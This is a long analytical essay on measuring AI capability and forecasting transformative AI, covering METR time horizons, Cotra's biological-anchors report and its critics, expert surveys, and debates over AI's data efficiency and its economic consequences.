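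METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks that were mostly in software and AI research. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour or that it can reliably do anything a person can do in an hour.

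The horizon also depends on whom METR times. METR uses only people's successful attempts, much as ARC Prize's baseline leaves out players who didn't finish. Familiarity with the work matters too. On some real software problems, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore seem much less impressive to an experienced team than to a new hire.

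### Whether one overall score makes sense

Psychologists sum up a person's abilities in one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They use the term general intelligence, or *g*, for whatever the tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without using this work.

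AI models' abilities also tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many of these abilities to be closely linked to the amount of computation used in pretraining. This is a good reason to rank models by a single score, but it doesn't justify putting people on the same scale, because every model could improve at everything and still have the same weak spots compared with a person.

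An average can hide those weak spots. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights used by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system can earn 9 points for speed even if it can't remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

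Using a different average doesn't solve this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the 57% comes from an arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because it scored 0% on storing memories. But if that score rose to 1%, the geometric mean would jump to about 39%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point. Neither change measures how much more useful the model would be.

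An overall score is easier to defend when its weights are chosen for a particular purpose. The Remote Labor Index counts every project equally, which suits someone who wants to know how many freelance projects AI can complete. Someone who wants to know how much income freelancers could lose should weight the projects by price, and a model that completed only the 120 cheapest would then score less than 50%. An employer can weight abilities by what a job requires. A system that scores zero on storing memories might be unsuitable for managing a client over several months, but the zero would hardly matter for translating a letter.

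## Forecasts that take the brain as their measure

To predict when AI will reach human level, a forecaster needs something that grows predictably, such as computation, and an estimate of how much of it advanced AI will take. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Carlsmith estimated the brain's FLOP/s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it.

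She defined TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. Nobody knows how much computation TAI would take, so she used biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might be of a similar size.

### The training formula

Four of Cotra's six anchors use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

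F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model, that material is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. In one of Cotra's worked examples, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the number of data points by about 74%.

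H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience that makes up one data point. It is defined as how long the model has to run, in subjective seconds, before one can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once. One that answers customers' calls may get it only when the call ends, so its horizon could be a few minutes. A model that got feedback only after spending years writing a novel would have a horizon of years.

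Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours to get good at one, and she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

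In 2020 that would have cost about $200 million, which Cotra thought explained why nobody had trained such a model. With a horizon of one second, it would have cost about $60,000.

Six years later, frontier models can learn the small games of ARC-AGI-3 in as few moves as people. Their training runs may be roughly the size she calculated, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But these models do much of their learning by predicting text, with a horizon of about a word, rather than by playing hour-long games from start to finish. They also get reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so their success doesn't prove that short horizons are enough.

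Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a horizon of years rests on learning efficiency. She thinks TAI would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would do jobs and research that its training didn't cover. Ordinary training is nowhere near that efficient, and she doubted that researchers could design an efficient enough method by hand. They would probably need meta-learning, in which training selects for a model that is itself a good learner. Evolution produced good learners in a similar way, with feedback that came once a generation, after months or years.

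There are several ways around such long waits. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can build long chains of reasoning out of short steps. Long-range skills might also be few and simple, so that most of the training can go to short ones. Cotra shows how much the computation needed for training depends on this last possibility. Suppose a share *q* of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of the remainder to skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 0.8, but 4.4 years if *q* is 0.2, in which case training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

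### Six anchors

The three neural-network anchors all start from a network about as powerful as the brain and differ only in the horizon. Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for the state of network design in 2020. Existing networks perform a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so a network with this F would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

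The genome anchor has the same F but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched only through genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains, and that researchers might find a similar shortcut. Each data point still lasts years because it represents a generation. Cotra doubts that anyone could design such a compact network soon. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's, so by the same logic a model that learns video games quickly should have cost only a few million dollars, but nobody had built one.

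The evolution anchor allows no shortcut and counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra takes the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a tiny worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
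| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
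| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no figure | 10% |

Cotra used ranges of values, so multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce her medians exactly (for the medium horizon, it gives about 2 × 10³⁵). The weights are her judgement of how likely each anchor is to be right. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution is close to the medium-horizon estimate.

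The last 10% covers the possibility that TAI would take more computation than evolution did. Cotra could imagine someone defending 25% but not 50%. By this count, training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution used in one second, and AlphaStar can do far more than the first jellyfish could.

Much of the difference between these figures comes from assumptions about how much experience a learner needs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is enough for 10¹⁵ seconds of experience, or a million 32-year lifetimes, and the medium-horizon median is enough for 3 billion. If a network of that size could learn from a single lifetime, as a person does, training it would take only 10²⁵ FLOP.

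### How the lifetime anchor rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Cotra multiplies this by about 1,000, partly because existing models had used far more than a lifetime of experience without being transformative. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading, and OpenAI Five, a program that plays the game Dota 2, on 200 lifetimes of play. Another reason is that babies may be born with priors that a model would need computation to learn.

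Another reason comes from Christiano's rough comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts. Artefacts tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the energy needed to make them, but only 10 to 1,000 times worse on the energy needed to run them. Cotra thinks training a model is more like making something than running it. She admits that the factor of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

This raises the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then adjusts for the fact that nobody had yet built TAI. AlphaStar's training, the largest run of 2019, took about 10²³ FLOP, and companies could have afforded much more if they had expected it to produce TAI. So she rules out everything below 10²³ FLOP and lowers the probability of totals between 10²³ and 10²⁷, most of all at the low end. The adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moves its median to about 10²⁸.

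Even after these changes, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. It could be right if a network much smaller than a brain were enough, but that would require engineers' designs to be far more efficient than evolution's. It could also be right if a brain-sized network learned from vastly less data than the trends suggested, but she knew of no way to achieve that soon. The anchor also implied a good chance that some company could already have developed TAI for between $30 million and $1 billion. If so, Cotra thought, investors would have noticed, and AI would already have been adding much more to the economy.

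### From computation to a date

To turn the required computation into a date, Cotra made three more estimates, which Epoch AI summarises. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

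Before the limits apply, these rates multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year in effective computation, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer who can afford twice as many operations and gets twice as much from each has four times as much.

The combined forecast gave TAI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

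### Whether brains and AI use computation comparably

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that forecasts of this kind never work. The piece is a dialogue in which he invented Open Philanthropy's replies. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation sounds reasonable only because people know so little about how either a brain or a future AI uses it.

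Yudkowsky also cited an earlier forecast as a failure. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky says Moravec expected strong AI at the same time, though other readers of Moravec dispute this. A supercomputer reached the speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts lack a measure of knowledge. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, which can be read off a graph, and on two things that can't: how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.

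Cotra did allow for growing knowledge by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two to three years, but Yudkowsky thought this rate failed when applied to the past. It implied that researchers with the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. In 2006, networks with many layers were only just becoming trainable, and there was no standard way to use much more computation to get better results. A new method can therefore both reduce the computation needed and make use of an amount of computation that an older method would have wasted.

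Yudkowsky concluded that the report gave very little information about when AGI would arrive. Separately, based on his own view of AI, he thought its dates were too late. If people insisted on using biology, he suggested they keep two anchors in mind, the computation used by evolution and the computation used by a single brain. As knowledge grows, the computation AGI actually requires should move from the first towards the second.

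Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that most of this critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build TAI and how closely the computation estimates should determine anyone's overall forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised but still finds the method useful for setting limits. He argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build TAI. If it would work by 2050, then 2050 is a rough upper limit on when TAI will arrive, because researchers may find a cleverer method first.

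According to Epoch AI, Cotra herself thought her model made early dates look too likely, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could get in the way. She also thought it made later dates look too unlikely, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

This defence works better for the median than for the early probabilities. An upper limit can't justify giving TAI only an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, because that figure is about how soon TAI might come. Karnofsky also didn't treat the report purely as a limit. In a summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the forecast he found most informative, but warned that it depended on many uncertain assumptions.

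Yudkowsky pointed out that the upper limit also depends on the brute-force method working at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Language models have since gone far past that, though developers have also changed how they train them. On this point, Cotra's assumption that bigger models would keep improving has held up better.

The 20-watt comparison overlooks the fact that scaling laws exist for computation but not for watts. Cotra used the brain to decide how large a network TAI would need, then used machine-learning evidence to estimate how much computation it would take to train. Yudkowsky's objection applies more to her choice of size than to her training estimate. Frontier models already rival professionals at some kinds of work with, by Patel's estimate, about a sixtieth of the parameters Cotra assumed for TAI.

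### Whether AI has to learn as efficiently as a brain

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that the brain's complexity and its ability to learn from so little are almost no evidence about how hard TAI is to build, though some people expect TAI to take a long time because of them. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough, human brains would still look just as they do. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators many more chances to kill an animal. Brains therefore had to evolve to learn efficiently, whereas engineers can often build a bigger network and train it for longer.

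Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the nineteenth century, people didn't understand how birds soar without flapping or how they keep their balance in the air. Aeroplanes still arrived at about the time when engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, though they used far more energy than birds do. Kokotajlo thinks the AI counterparts of engine power are network size and training length, so the comparable milestone would be a network as large as a brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

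Kokotajlo guessed the pattern before an assistant collected the engine data, which makes the result more impressive. But it covers only one invention, and he calls it weak evidence. He would like to see a study of other inventions that have natural counterparts.

Data efficiency could still be a good reason to expect a long wait. Someone making this case has to show that TAI requires it and that researchers won't achieve it soon after they have brain-sized networks. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument. A system that learned to run a company or design chips too slowly would find its skills out of date, or would make expensive mistakes on the way. Researchers have also tried for decades to make AI learn from less data, and larger networks improve too gradually to close the gap. He isn't convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency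 of birds.

Later evidence has weakened both parts of the argument, at least for some tasks. Language models have become much more capable while still training on vastly more text than people encounter, and on ARC-AGI-3 they learn new games as efficiently as people do. But even if TAI doesn't require efficient learning, better learning methods would make it affordable sooner. In Cotra's formula, a model that needs a tenth as many data points takes a tenth as much computation to train.

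Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, took this further by assuming, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep neural networks, and that people can understand this algorithm and will eventually discover it. Most of Cotra's reasons for giving the lifetime anchor so little weight then no longer apply. The brain's algorithm presumably needs about as little data as a brain does, whatever the trends for neural networks. And the absence of TAI so far wouldn't count against the anchor, because companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

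Byrnes also questioned the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of how much computation a computer would need to do the brain's work, so adding an allowance for the inefficiency of human technology counts the same thing twice. Byrnes thought the factor should be well below 1, since running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the cells that run it.

On these assumptions, Byrnes found it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that training TAI would cost less than $10 million. Developers might have mature systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

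The double-counting objection is a fair criticism of Christiano's comparison with nature, but it doesn't remove the other main reason for the factor of 1,000, which is that existing models need much more data than people. That reason disappears only if the new algorithm learns like a brain. Byrnes's scenario also has no date, because the ten years begin with a discovery that no trend in computation can predict. Developers can already afford many times 10²⁴ FLOP, so if he is right, they just don't know the algorithm yet.

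### What had happened by 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges the report's median forecast to be about twenty years too late. By his account, most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra herself had moved to 2040 by 2022. He attributes most of the error to one estimate. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the rate estimated from later data was 3 times. She also made smaller errors in the same direction, so her estimates implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

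Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't tune their methods directly to a goal that nobody has reached. Keeping the study's rate would have avoided about a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander cites later research which found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

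A simplified calculation can separate the effect of growth from the effect of the anchor. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective computation is multiplied by *g* every year, the time it takes to reach a requirement of *C* is

years after 2020 = log(C ÷ 10²³) ÷ log g

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
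| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The table assumes that growth never slows, which is unrealistic for the later dates. Cotra expected rapid growth until 2025 and slower growth afterwards. If growth fell from 3.6-fold to 2.5-fold in 2025, the medium-horizon date would move from 2041 to about 2047, and her limits on spending and prices would delay it further. That is roughly how the report arrives at a median of 2052.

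The table supports Alexander's view that algorithms were the main problem with the growth estimate. With the medium horizon, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date from 2041 to 2032, while correcting only the growth in physical computation moves it to 2037.

Alexander's other claim, that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, is less convincing. He correctly points out that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast, because the medium horizon is near the middle of the distribution and the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. But that balance depends on Cotra's weights. At 3.6-fold growth, replacing the medium horizon with the lifetime anchor brings the date forward by about twelve years, compared with about ten years from keeping the medium horizon and raising growth to 10.7-fold. Someone who had trusted the lifetime anchor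 in 2020 and accepted Cotra's growth estimate would have forecast 2029, well within the range of current forecasts.

Faster growth makes the anchor matter less. Every factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth but only about one year at 10.7-fold. The dates for the lifetime and long-horizon anchors are 18 years apart at the slower rate and ten years apart at the faster one, which is still a large difference for dates so close to the present.

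Alexander also reports a corrected forecast of 2030. John Crox produced it by putting the newer growth figures into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, rather than rerunning Cotra's. Davidson's model adds the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043 before the correction, so part of the move from the 2050s to 2030 comes from using a different model.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, have accepted fast growth and still thought TAI unlikely by 2070. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which they estimated some of the growth rates in Cotra's model. With their estimates, the model gives TAI about a 35% chance of arriving by 2070. When the organisers asked directly, the median superforecaster gave it 3.75%. Their growth rates can't explain that difference. The superforecasters may have doubted the anchors,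 or the idea that enough computation will bring TAI.

At 10.7-fold annual growth, effective computation passed the lifetime median in 2025 and reached about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude gives a similar figure, since 10²⁶ FLOP with six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. The world economy is growing much more slowly than 30% a year. This is weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, because half of its distribution is above the median and an economy takes time to absorb a new technology.

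Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor can already be ruled out. He argues that METR's results show models handling tasks that take people hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience in one training data point. If a model can do hours of work after learning largely from next-word prediction, that is a reason to take short training horizons more seriously. The short-horizon anchor's median forecast also isn't until 2028, even at the faster growth rate.

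Yudkowsky was right that the report's median was too late. So far, as Alexander notes, the reason has been that deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected, rather than that a new kind of AI replaced it. This still fits part of Yudkowsky's criticism, because Cotra's estimate of how quickly better knowledge reduces the need for computation was wrong.

Cotra worked much more on the uncertainty about the requirement than on the uncertainty about growth. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but that she gave relatively little time to prices, algorithms and spending. Alexander quotes a similar criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for some of the growth rates. If Cotra had allowed for growth anywhere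 from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold, the medium horizon alone would have given dates from 2031 to 2041, and she would probably have given TAI a better chance of arriving early.

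## What the learning gap implies for when AI can do human work

Cotra worked out a date from an estimate of computation. Other forecasters ask experts for a date directly, but their answers depend heavily on how the question describes human work.

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question, 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves.

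| What machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The median date for occupations is 69 years later than the median date for tasks. This is inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap from 2016, when 352 researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task within about 45 years and that all occupations would be fully automated within 122 years.

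Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. People answered the question about all occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The dates also depended on the form of the answer. People who gave a year for each probability put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put them 34 years away. The 2047 date is an average of the two.

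Other surveys have had worse problems with wording. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people in a 2023 survey gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and were shown examples of rare events, their estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

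More recently, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050.

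This puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%. The experts' other figures suggest that the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move the surveys' dates earlier, though errors in 18-month forecasts don't show how large the errors in 25-year forecasts will be.

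### Legg's and Hassabis's definitions

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both expect AGI within a few years but mean different things by it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. In December 2025, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

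Legg would test for minimal AGI by giving a system all the typical human tasks. If it passed, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for something it couldn't do. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Hassabis sets a higher standard. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, an October 2026 profile, he describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain and expects it within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. In December, Legg put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. The two men's headline dates are close, but on the more demanding definition they were two to six years apart.

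Hassabis's own date has moved a long way. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him saying in January that AGI was 5 to 10 years off. At the time, he wanted AGI to include the physical skill of elite athletes, which he said robotics was still far from matching. The October profile mentions only cognitive abilities. If he no longer requires physical skill, his date has changed partly because the target is easier.

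He has also proposed an "Einstein test". According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), the test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) instead gives the cut-off as 1901 and the target as Einstein's discoveries of 1905. This would partly test learning efficiency, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today.

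### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the gap in data puts AGI far off, and gives it much less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2034. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires fast learning, that AI learns very slowly, and that more data and computation can't make up for that slowness.

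The main example is AlphaStar. Bouchard counts 60,000 years of self-play and compares this with a generous estimate of 23 years of play for a human professional, which makes people more than 2,500 times as fast at learning the game. With the LessWrong essay's figure of 13,300 years of self-play, the ratio is about 580. The best human players may also have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar couldn't adapt to them.

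Bouchard gives several reasons why developers can't supply 2,500 times as much data. One is electricity. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that repeating the scale-up developers have already done in reinforcement learning for language models would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Another is that the data for many skills doesn't exist. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy, business negotiations happen in private, and few people film themselves using obscure factory tools. Data that does exist goes out of date as the world changes.

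Some of these arguments are less convincing now than when they were made. Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but by October 2026 Mint's profile listed proving mathematical conjectures among the things AI already does. Frontier models now learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 in as few moves as people. The electricity argument depends on developers continuing to rely mainly on more computation, but Kaplan credits better algorithms for much of Anthropic's recent progress. The points about missing data and a changing world remain more convincing.

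The argument also doesn't justify such a confident forecast. Bouchard says nobody knows when researchers will find what is missing, and that it could take more than 100 years. If the discovery were equally likely to come in any of the next hundred years, it would have about a 9% chance of coming by 2034. Even if only one such discovery in ten led to AGI in time, the chance would be 0.9%, 45 times Bouchard's upper limit.

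Byrnes also thinks current algorithms lack something fundamental, but he expects the missing method to need very little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that AGI as capable and fast as a person will take about one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU), even to train from scratch. He says he bases this less on the data gap than on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. His earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats that estimate as an upper limit on what AGI would need.

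His claim holds only if the brain's computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A good gaming GPU performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain performs 10¹³, the GPU could repeat 32 years of its computation in about three years. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, the GPU would need over 300 years. Memory is another obstacle. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or one for every 1,600 synapses in the brain.

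One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. That example is weak because companies never spent billions of dollars trying to improve suitcases.

Bouchard and Byrnes can both be right about what AI lacks, but they disagree about how long it will take to find and how quickly AGI would follow. Byrnes points out that language models went from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams in 2025. Bouchard replies that they still weren't AGI after those seven years. Even Byrnes doesn't expect AGI until somewhat later than 2032.

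The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions. Its writer thinks that unfair comparisons create most of the gap and that known methods, such as world models and replay, can close most of the rest. These methods usually save data by using more computation, so the writer expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer GPU can supply. But the writer sees no need to wait for a wholly new kind of AI. That view depends on whether methods that work in games and small experiments also work across most human jobs. The training methods measured so far save a factor of 5 to 13, far short of a thousand.

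### When wasteful training pays

Patel thinks that the gap is real and large, but that AI can take over a lot of work without closing it. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. *The data black hole at the center of AI* explains that a model can be worth training this way because the developer can divide the cost among billions of sessions.

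Suppose training a model in one skill costs $20 million and training a person in it costs $20,000. Each user is an employer who would otherwise train one person. The last column assumes that a model needing a tenth as much data would cost a tenth as much to train.

| Users | Training cost per user, AI | Training cost per user, person | AI that needs a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 million | $20,000 | $200,000 |
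| 1,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 million | $2 | $20,000 | $0.20 |

With ten million users, training the model could take a thousand times as much data as it does now and still cost less than training the people. Better learning efficiency would save each user only $1.80. With ten users, training the model costs a hundred times as much as training the people, and a tenfold improvement in learning efficiency would still leave it more expensive.

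Employers also pay wages, and running a model costs money. If *C* is the cost of training the model, *N* the number of users, *h* the cost of training a person, *w* the yearly wage for this part of the job, *r* the yearly cost of running the model and *T* the number of years before the skill goes out of date, AI is cheaper when

C/N < h + T × (w − r)

If the wage is $30,000, running the model costs $5,000 and the skill lasts one year, AI is cheaper only with at least 445 users. If the skill lasts five years, 138 users are enough. With ten users, the skill would have to last about 79 years.

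So slow learning protects jobs that few people do or that change quickly, but offers little protection to common, stable work, however much extra data the model needs. The formula assumes that developers can get the data if they pay enough, which is doubtful for psychotherapy. It also assumes that AI does the work as well as people do, and AI agents still fail at most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

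### Work that requires learning on the spot

Few whole occupations are rare or fast-changing, but many contain small tasks that are. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said this was a standard image-recognition problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the next task would need its own training too. A human colleague, by contrast, learns such tasks from a few corrections.

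Patel says most jobs involve about a hundred such judgements a day, which vary between people and from one day to the next. If so, training AI on a fixed list of skills could not automate even one job. Patel also bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful.

The argument is weaker if a model can learn to read the laboratory's slides from instructions and a few labelled examples. Models already learn unfamiliar notation and small games this way, through in-context learning. A laboratory could test in an afternoon whether this also works for macrophages. It is harder to tell whether a model can keep hundreds of such lessons and combine them over months, as an experienced employee does.

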